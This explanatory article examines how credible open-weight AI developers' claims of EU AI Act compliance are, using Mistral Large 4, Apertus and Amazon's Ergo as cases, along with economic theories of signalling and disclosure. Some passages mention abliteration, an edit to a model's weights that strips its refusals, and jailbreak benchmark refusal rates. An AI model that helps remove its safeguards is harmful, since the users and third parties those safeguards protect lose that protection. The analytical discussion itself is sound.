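# How credible are self-declared safety compliance claims for openly released models?

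## Open-weight models and the rules their developers say they meet

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The strongest models mostly stay on their developers' own servers, where customers use them over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Developers who do this often also make compliance claims, for example that the model complies with the European Union's AI Act, follows an official code or meets a safety standard. Usually nobody outside the organisation has confirmed these claims. Their credibility depends first on what developers release and what the rules require of them.

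### What a downloader gets

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account or contact with the developer. They can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, or compress it to fit smaller hardware. Where the licence allows, they can publish the result under a new name. The developer cannot recall these copies or push a fix to them. Mistral, the French company behind Large 4, has acknowledged that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and has promised tighter safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Mistral Large 4* that people who run the weights themselves get such updates only if they download a new version.

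Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 29 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, so most users will need a data centre or a hosting firm. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the preview in early October and the release, so the published model differs from the preview of the same name.

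Amazon (2026) followed on 1 December with Ergo, which customers can run on their own hardware or customise with their own data. *Ergo*, the model's listing in the software directory TrustList, gives the download size as 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, depending on numerical precision. In its announcement, Amazon reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than Ergo on several of the tests used to compare them.

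EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS develop Apertus together. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported in July 2026 that the new version also handles images and audio. On the project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, the developers describe the training data, code, weights and methods as documented and reproducible. That makes Apertus a fully open model, meaning an open-weight model whose training data, code and training records are also public.

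Outsiders who have a model's weights can test claims about its behavior more easily than claims about its training. On its release page, Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the relevant prompts in three test sets, and that the model has "clear lineage from inception to release". Anyone with the hardware can run such prompts on the downloaded model and count the refusals. Checking the lineage claim would require the training data and records, because the weights reveal very little about what went into training.

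Developers of open-weight models often withhold information about their training data. In the European Open Source AI Index, a public database of what developers disclose, the entry *Mistral Large 3* lists a standard open-source licence and public weights for Mistral's previous large model, but no information on its pretraining or fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the index on the day the model was released, called the practice "open-washing" and argued that neither performance evaluation nor compliance testing is possible without documented data. The claim about performance goes too far, because people regularly test open-weight models, though without the data they can't rule out that the test questions were in the training set. Liesenfeld has a point about compliance, at least for claims about what the developer trained on.

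An earlier version of the Apertus home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, had the heading "Compliant at Scale" above text that began "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". The current page has "Responsible at Scale" in the same spot and doesn't mention the Act there.

### What the AI Act requires of a model

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places its duties for models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. It applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers American and Chinese developers as well as Mistral. The definition of market supply requires a commercial activity, which leaves some room for argument about whether the Act covers a university project that gives its model away.

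A general-purpose AI model, in the Act's vocabulary, is one that can do many different tasks and go into many products. Article 53, in the current wording that the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules.
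- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the opt-outs by which rightholders reserve their works from data mining.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content on an official template (the public summary).

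None of these is a safety requirement in the ordinary sense. A provider could satisfy all four with a model that refuses nothing.

The safety duties in Article 55 apply only to systemic-risk models, which the Act treats as among the most capable. Their providers must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on against cyberattack.

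The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk.

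By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would take about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token and would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations at roughly 34 trillion tokens, before any compute for reinforcement learning. Cornelißen reported at the release that Mistral's detailed technical report, where a reader would look for the token count, was still to come.

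### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from the first two of these duties, the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, if they meet two conditions. They must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and they must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Under the same conditions, Article 54 exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. The duties concerning the copyright policy and the public summary still apply. Neither condition covers training data, so a model whose data stays secret can still qualify.

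| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

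A provider loses the exemption entirely if its model poses systemic risk. It can also fail to qualify because of the licence, even if it announces the model as "open". Mistral released Large 4 under an adapted version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive open-source text. Cornelißen explains that an added paragraph requires firms that sell access to hosted models to get a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require a separate agreement only once group revenue reaches 20 million dollars, and they oblige very large products to display the model's name. Ergo comes under Amazon's own licence, according to TrustList.

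Article 53(2) requires a licence to allow "usage" but doesn't specify how much restriction is too much. Still, a licence that bars a whole line of business from commercial use unless the developer agrees does not look like a free and open-source licence in the usual sense. On that reading, Mistral owes all four duties for Large 4. It has a much stronger case for the exemption with Large 3, which has a standard Apache 2.0 licence, at least as far as the licence goes.

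When an exempt developer says its model complies with the AI Act's rules for models, the claim covers little more than a copyright policy and a published summary. The regulator may also have less paperwork on that model than on a closed one, although the developer must still cooperate with the authorities when they ask.

### The 2026 amendments and the dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026 (law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the dates for general-purpose models, so developers of those models cannot cite the postponement as a reason to delay compliance.

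The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the EU market on or after that date. The AI Office had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, but it can now demand information and impose fines, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). How it will use those powers is hard to predict, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), because the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred first tool, while several other European bodies have called for strong enforcement. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that people have been downloading since early 2025 may therefore lawfully have no public summary today, while the duties applied to Large 4 and Ergo from the day they reached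 the EU market.

### Signing a code, meeting a standard

Providers need some way of showing that they have met these broad duties, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, summarises the Code's three chapters.

Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard documentation form for each model, keep it for at least ten years, and normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. The chapter does not apply to free and open-source models without systemic risk.

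The Copyright chapter commits signatories to crawl only content they may lawfully access, not to bypass paywalls, to obey the machine-readable files that list what crawlers should skip on a website, and to give rightholders a contact for complaints. Following the chapter does not guarantee that a provider has obeyed copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and is by far the most demanding. Signatories write a framework with defined tiers of risk, decide before release whether the risks are acceptable, and submit a report on the model to the AI Office. They give independent evaluators free access and report the most serious incidents within days. An important detail for open-weight models is that signatories must guard a model against unauthorised access only until they publish its weights or retire it.

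The value of a signature therefore depends on who signs. Only the Copyright chapter applies to a developer whose models all fall under the open-source exemption, because the exemption removes the Transparency chapter's requirements and the safety chapter never applied.

A harmonised standard gives a provider stronger legal support than the Code. It is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law treats it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless an authority shows otherwise. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption. Article 53(4) lets them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but the AI Office may still decide that they have not demonstrated it. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission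 another adequate means of compliance.

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. They reasoned in the preamble that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Article 53(4) still mentions "an approved code of practice", apparently left over from the original text.

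The Act also provides no certificate for a model. It uses the CE mark only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and only to show that they meet the requirements for high-risk uses. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* includes software that sorts job applications and software that scores exams among its examples of high-risk systems. If a company builds a tool for sorting CVs on top of Large 4, the tool will need a CE mark once the high-risk rules apply, but the mark will not cover the model inside it. An "AI Act certified" badge on a model card, the descriptive page that developers publish with a model, does not correspond to any certification in the law. The closest equivalent is the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish. It identifies the models that carry extra duties but doesn't show whether their providers have met them.

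### Who does the checking

Because there is no official certificate, a reader has to ask who examined the model. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own work. A self-declaration is a compliance claim backed only by the party that makes it, so it rests on a first-party assessment at best. In a second-party assessment, the examiner is a customer or somebody else with an interest in using the model. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both, and it becomes a third-party certification if that body states in writing that the product meets a named standard. The AI Office is a regulator and does not fit any of these categories. It can examine a model when it sees reason to, but the fact that it has not acted against a model does not mean it has approved it.

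Large 4 has undergone all three kinds of assessment, but they measured what the model can do or will refuse to do, not whether Mistral had met any duty under the Act. Mistral itself measured the 96.6% refusal rate. Booz Allen, a consultancy that wants to tailor the model for its clients, tested it on an internal benchmark for source-code security, and Mistral quoted its favourable verdict on the model's release page. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave the model 26 points on its general index, as Cornelißen reported, against 32 each for the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Mistral ranked Large 4 among the world's most capable open models and presented coding tests first, on some of which it does outscore all other open models. Both accounts can be accurate because Mistral chose which comparisons to publish.

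## What a compliance claim asserts and what would show it false

A developer who calls a model compliant could mean that a document exists, that the team followed a certain process, that the model has a certain property, or that the developer has met a legal duty. Readers tend to treat these as the same claim, but different evidence would refute each one, and different people hold that evidence.

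### Four kinds of claim

Claims that a document exists are the easiest to check. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the AI Act's official template, completed for the newest version of Apertus, 1.5. If the institute had announced a summary without publishing one, anyone could have looked for the file and found nothing. Claims about dates are harder to check. Providers must fill in the template before a model reaches the EU market. The institute says Apertus 1.5 reached that market on 14 July 2026 and the summary was last updated on 17 July. An earlier version may well have been online in time, but only an archived copy or a version history would prove it.

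Process claims concern what people did while making the model. In *Apertus*, a July 2026 conference paper, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report that they pretrained only on openly available data and respected robots.txt exclusions (websites' instructions to crawlers) retroactively. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by the time they checked, they also removed pages that others had collected from it years earlier. A single leftover page from such a site would refute the claim. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding one, because the developers name their datasets and have promised to publish the versions they prepared.

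The public summary narrows this claim considerably. The team's opt-out list dates from January 2025, and the team reused it for Apertus 1.5, whose training data run to April 2026. The data could therefore still include old pages from a site that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025. That would contradict the paper's abstract, which gives no date for the list, but not the summary, which does.

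In the summary, the institute also describes a strict policy against share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to publish the result on the same terms. Yet its list of audio data includes The People's Speech, a collection under a mixture of share-alike and ordinary attribution licences. The institute notes that it used only the permitted parts of two other mixed collections, but it includes no such note for this one. This could be a mistake in the form or a breach of the policy, and inspecting the data would show which.

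Nobody outside Mistral can refute its account of how it trained Large 4 without a leak, a lawsuit or a demand from the AI Office. The company reports that it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, and it advertises the model's "clear lineage". Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which predates Large 4, quotes the company's general policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

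When a model's weights are open, the public can test claims about its properties. Mistral reported that its model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which it called the highest rate it had measured among open models, and it named the three public test sets it used (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). In the same tests, Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Anyone rerunning the tests would need to know which of the model's three reasoning modes Mistral used, what instructions preceded each prompt, and whether a half-answer counts as a refusal. Counting half-answers differently could put Kimi K3 ahead of Mistral's model, but the gap to DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too large for that to change the order.

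Small differences in wording also change what would refute a property claim. During training, the Apertus team excluded about one token in fifty from the prediction targets so that the model would not learn long passages by heart. In the public summary, the Swiss National AI Institute states that this technique "disables" verbatim memorisation of sequences longer than 50 tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe it as "strongly suppressing" verbatim recall. One memorised passage of 60 tokens would refute "disables". Such a passage could easily exist, since a model can often guess a missing word from the words around it. To refute "strongly suppressing", a tester would first need the developers to specify how much recall is too much.

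A claim to have met a legal duty usually includes several of the other kinds of claim. The copyright duty, for instance, requires a provider to have a written policy and put it into practice. The claim also depends on a judgement about which duties apply. An outsider can refute it by showing that one required element is missing, but confirming it is much harder because the developer holds most of the records and the courts make the final decision on what the Act means.

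### From "compliant" to a promise

Some developers word these claims much more strongly than others. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS developed the first Apertus "with due consideration to" Swiss data protection law, Swiss copyright law and the AI Act's transparency obligations, according to the release text in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The signatories section of the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Amazon, which makes Ergo, and IBM, which makes the open-weight Granite models. When Mistral announced Large 4 in October, it promised to release the weights by the end of the month.

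| Wording | Who used it, and for what | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Compliant" | Hernández-Cano and colleagues, in the title of their paper on Apertus | Nothing, until someone names the rule |
| "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" | The Apertus developers, on an earlier home page | A requirement that applied and that they did not meet |
| "With due consideration to" | The Apertus developers, announcing the first version | Proof that nobody considered the rules |
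| "Signatory" | A status that Amazon and IBM hold as companies | The company's absence from the official list |
| "Weights drop end of this month" | Mistral, on 6 October 2026 | No weights by 1 November |

The wordings lower in the table are weaker but no harder to check. "Compliant" sounds strongest, but as it stands is almost impossible to refute. Mistral's promise about the weights specified a date and a result that anyone could see, and the company kept it two days early. In the same announcement, Mistral also promised to share "further details" on its post-training methods, which is so loose that one extra paragraph would fulfil it.

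Three of the five wordings come from one project, and the practice behind them hardly differs, so a stronger word is not a sign of a better-run project. "With due consideration to" may even be the most candid of the three, since it is unclear whether the Act covers a university project, but it commits the developers to almost nothing.

"Signatory" describes a company, and Amazon signed the code in 2025, long before Ergo existed. The European Commission explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act "by adhering to the code". Signing is therefore a promise to adhere, and whether Amazon followed the code when it made Ergo is a separate question about process.

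### Exemptions and partial signatures

An exempt open-source developer with a copyright policy and a public summary can truthfully claim full compliance with Article 53. But readers will assume it has written technical documentation, which the exemption does not require. The most promising way to refute such a claim is to challenge the developer's exempt status.

Apertus shows why a developer that relies on an exemption should name it in the claim. The model's licence is Apache 2.0, but the developers added an acceptable use policy. Contributors to the *Apertus* forum thread pointed out that the policy contains obligations missing from the licence, such as a promise to indemnify the two universities against third-party claims, and that people who get the model from someone redistributing it under Apache 2.0 need only follow that licence. It is unclear whether the policy disqualifies the project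 from the exemption. The institute is Swiss, but in the public summary, the field for an authorised EU representative contains only the template's instruction. That would point to a breach unless the project is exempt.

The Code of Practice raises a similar problem. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The statement "xAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice" is accurate, but most readers would take it to cover copyright. The signature would commit xAI to nothing on a model below the systemic-risk class. A developer that signs the whole Code but publishes only exempt open-source models commits itself in practice only on copyright. Both companies can call themselves signatories, even though they have no commitments in common in practice. Naming the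 chapters signed and the models they cover would remove the ambiguity.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several other companies signed a declaration at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Anyone can verify that the companies signed, but it is much less clear what would count as breaking the commitments.

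Some compliance claims are specific enough to be shown false. Under the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. A signatory that released such a model without saying anything about its risks would be in breach. The same developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, again, "as appropriate", so a company that refused every evaluator could still claim to comply by saying that none of the evaluations was appropriate.

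The shutdown commitment covers very little for open weights. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", so Mistral could comply fully while every downloaded copy of Large 4 kept running. The declaration also mentions abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but developers only "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it. It is hard to imagine what a developer could do that would breach that acknowledgement.

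Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk. CeSIA is right about most of the text, with the disclosure commitment as the main exception. Google and Meta did not sign, so a signature distinguishes some companies from others, but it is weak evidence of how any of them will behave.

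A claim to have signed the Paris Call does not establish which text the company signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The copy that Government.nl posted a day later lists nine governments and nine companies, and omits Sakana AI. The French and Dutch copies include "verification" in a list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. The Prime Minister of Canada noted that the statement was still "being updated". Anyone who cites the declaration on a model card would need to give the version and the date.

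### True sentences that mislead

A claim can mislead readers even if no one can refute it. In October Mistral announced that Large 4 would be available in a European deployment that the company runs itself, "under European law". The phrase describes Mistral's hosted service, but a hurried buyer could easily take it to mean that the model complies with European law wherever it runs, including on the buyer's own machines.

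The Apertus summary has a subtler example. The Swiss National AI Institute ticked "No" on the template's question about whether it has signed the Code of Practice. A few lines later, it refers readers to "our Code of Practice" for a summary of its copyright policy. The link leads to a file with "EU_Code_of_Practice" in its name, stored with the previous version of the model. Developers may follow the Code without signing it, so none of this is false, and the ticked box shows that the institute was not hiding anything. But someone who found only the file would probably conclude that the institute had signed.

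To catch cases like these, a checker has to write down what an ordinary reader would believe after reading the claim and then ask what would refute that belief.

### Lawful but unsafe, safe but unlawful

Even a true and well-understood legal claim is weak evidence of safety. The Act's duties for ordinary models don't stop a provider from publishing the weights first and promising tighter safeguards later, as Mistral did with Large 4. Even for systemic-risk models, the Act sets no fixed level of safety that a model must reach. The developer's paperwork is also no less accurate after someone removes the refusals from a downloaded copy.

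A firm can also break the law without putting anyone in danger. For example, a small firm might put a general-purpose chatbot on the EU market in 2026 that is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, but never publish the required public summary of its training data. Lawmakers wanted the summary mainly so that copyright holders and others with a stake in the data could enforce their rights, and publishing it would not make the chatbot any safer.

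People also disagree about which behaviour is safe. Mistral argued in October that refusals by model providers can block defenders during a security incident. It cited a test in which a model has to reproduce and then patch a real vulnerability in open-source software. Large 4 scored 82%, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Three weeks later Mistral offered the 96.6% refusal rate as evidence that safety had improved. Both results can be accurate if the model is good at telling defenders from attackers. But a request to reproduce a vulnerability looks much the same from either, and the AI Act does not specify how often a model should agree to one.

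### One claim rewritten

"Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" leaves out which model, which requirements and what evidence. Using the details in the Apertus summary, the developers could replace part of it with a statement like this one, which is invented for illustration:

> This statement, dated 17 July 2026, covers Apertus-1.5-70B, meaning the weight files with the hashes listed below. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, in the wording in force on 14 July 2026, required us to have a policy for respecting opt-outs from data mining. Under that policy, we removed every page of the websites on the attached list from the text training data. Each of those websites had blocked at least one common AI crawler by January 2025. The filtered data and the filtering code are at the addresses below. If the filtered data contains even one page from a listed website, this statement is false.

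A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so the statement cannot be applied to a later version or a modified copy. The statement dates the legal wording because the 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the model reached the market.

The new version is far less impressive than the old one because it leaves out images and audio, websites missing from the list, and every opt-out after January 2025. But readers can see those gaps and decide whether they matter. A developer who drafts such a statement will also notice which attachments are missing. When the Swiss National AI Institute last updated its summary, it had published the text-filtering code for the first Apertus but listed the code for version 1.5 as "soon to come".

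## When a voluntary claim carries information

Someone with the right records and enough patience could settle most claims about open-weight models, but the ordinary reader of a model card has neither and must judge the claims unchecked. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly for used cars, job applicants and shop goods. In their models, an unchecked claim can be informative only if people who lack the claimed quality find the claim harder or riskier to make than people who have it.

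### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them.

In his worked example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. Buyers value that car at 0.75, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. If the price is cut, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and buyers still value the average car at less than its price. The same is true at every price.

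Most people download open-weight models for free, so prices will not cause this market to collapse. But Akerlof's point about incentives still applies. When buyers judge by the average, the reward for one seller's good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. A developer that pays engineers to filter its training data therefore gets the same credit as one that only claims to. Akerlof also argued that dishonest sellers cause two losses, the money cheated buyers lose and the honest business that is driven out. Here, the second loss would be the filtering that developers stop paying for.

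He listed some remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name works because disappointed customers can take their business elsewhere, but for some goods buyers never find out that the quality was poor. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced what economists now call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. After a car repair, for example, the car runs again, but the owner still doesn't know whether it needed the new gearbox. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observed that customers still have this worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid. By contrast, buyers can inspect clothes before paying (a search good) and can judge wine by drinking it (an experience good), two examples from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The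 Economics of Credence Goods*.

A single model has qualities of all these kinds. A user can read the licence before downloading the model and will learn from use how well it writes code. But someone could run Mistral's Large 4 for years without learning whether the company respected websites' opt-outs when it gathered the training data. Compliance with the AI Act's copyright duty is therefore a credence quality, and a developer that lies about it will not lose customers because they were disappointed when they used the model.

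### How far a claim should move a reader

The information in a claim depends on how often compliant developers make it compared with non-compliant ones. Divide the first frequency by the second and the result is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

*odds of compliance after the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio*

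*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the same ratio to define good and bad news. News is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so a compliance claim that every developer makes is neutral.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that 300 of 1,000 developers comply and 90% of those 300 say so, which makes 270 true claims. If 80% of the 700 non-compliant developers also claim to comply, they add 560 false claims. Only 270 of the 830 claims are then true, so seeing a claim should raise a reader's estimate that the developer complies from 30% to only about 33%. If just 10% of the non-compliant developers make the claim, there are 70 false claims and the estimate rises to about 79%. The wording of the claim and the number of compliant developers are the same in both cases.

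| Compliant developers who claim | Non-compliant developers who claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a claim | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 20 | 90% | 21% |

The bottom row represents a narrow, dated claim with the evidence attached. Fewer than half of the compliant developers make this claim, because the paperwork is burdensome. But it is the most informative claim in the table, since almost no non-compliant developer can make it. Its absence is only weak evidence of a breach, because so many compliant developers don't make it either.

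The share of developers who comply matters as much as the ratio. If only 10% complied, a claim with a ratio of 9 would raise a reader's belief that the developer complied to just 50%. Repeating the claim adds little, because a developer that has put "compliant" on the model card will put it in the press release too, whether or not it is true. A reader therefore shouldn't multiply by the ratio again each time the word appears somewhere new.

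The false claims in these calculations include honest mistakes. A developer that misreads an exemption or wrongly trusts someone else's dataset misleads readers as much as one that lies.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

A developer can type "AI Act compliant" on a model card in a few seconds. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such talk can convey coarse information when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want different things. The sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

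Suppose a developer knows how fully it complies, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Readers want to trust it exactly that much, but the developer wants 0.1 more trust than it deserves. If readers took its figure at face value, it would overstate its compliance by 0.1. If they subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would overstate by 0.2, and so on. No exact figure can therefore be credible.

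Developers can still credibly make a rougher report. For example, those below 0.3 could say "low" and the rest "high". Readers would respond to each word with the average of the group that uses it, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 0.3 do better with "low", and those above it do better with "high". The more extra trust developers want, the lower the dividing line, and it reaches zero when they want 0.25 extra. From then on, every developer says "high" and readers learn nothing.

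A voluntary claim carries no information when the developer wants as much trust as it can get, whatever the facts. This probably describes most companies that put "compliant" on a release page, though they don't have that incentive for everything they write there. For example, the Swiss National AI Institute said it had not signed the Code of Practice, and it had little to gain from lying about that. Readers can usually believe such admissions at little risk, even when they can't check them.

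Compliance claims are seldom pure cheap talk, because a false one may bring some embarrassment or legal trouble. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work has assumed either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie at no cost. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied the intermediate case by adding a second kind of message that is costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, so a token risk of embarrassment should add little to a claim's credibility.

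### Signals that are harder to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones when both will say they are able. Education can separate them even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able applicants need less money, time and effort to complete it.

In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. Education level *y* costs less able workers *y* and able workers half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers won't get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. Able workers will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only able workers get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of ability.

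Education works as a signal because it is more difficult or expensive for one group than for the other. Spence noted that if it were equally difficult and expensive for both, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a badge that any developer could buy for a million euros would be useless as a signal, despite its price.

In Spence's model, employers find out after hiring how productive each worker is, and they revise their beliefs if education turns out not to predict productivity. Readers of a claim about training data get no such feedback, so they can go on trusting a worthless signal indefinitely. Spence also warned that the same characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability and not another. Similarly, a developer's care with copyright is poor evidence that its model will refuse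 to help with a cyberattack.

The job applicants in Spence's "Job Market Signaling" enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth. Mistral and Amazon release models repeatedly, so they have more to lose from a false claim, provided someone eventually exposes it.

### What silence shows

Some economists have argued that readers can learn the truth even from developers who would prefer to hide it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller labels the box "at least six", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same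 reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

In what economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose first to stand apart from the rest, the next best then have the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst are silent. If this happened in AI, a developer that published nothing about its training data would be the one with the worst data, and readers could infer this without a law requiring disclosure.

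Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. He then considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In that case, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that anything missing is no better than the worst fact reported. This second version is a good model of release pages like Mistral's for Large 4, which puts the coding tests first.

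*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic unravelling result, and hardly any of them fit open-weight models well.

| Assumption | Does it fit compliance by open-weight developers? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | No. A developer can be careful about copyright and careless about security |
| Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers don't | Partly. Developers often train on collections that others assembled |
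| Disclosure is free | Nearly, for a copyright policy; not for training data |
| Competitors don't react to each other's disclosures | Doubtful. Developers can study and copy what their rivals publish |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Doubtful. Many users gain nothing themselves when a developer respects an opt-out |
| Buyers are alike | No. A bank and a hobbyist care about different things |
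| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Often not |
| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | No. Readers don't know what share of developers comply |

When disclosure is costly, a reader can't assume that a developer who publishes nothing has the worst data. According to the theory that Dranove and Jin reviewed, only sellers above some threshold of quality will disclose in that case. The developers who stay silent can therefore include some whose data are respectable but not good enough to justify the cost.

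A developer that knows of a problem in its dataset can also keep quiet if some developers really don't know what their datasets contain, because outsiders may assume it is one of them. Compulsory disclosure can lead companies to learn less about their own products. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. A developer that must describe its training content might likewise choose not to examine it closely.

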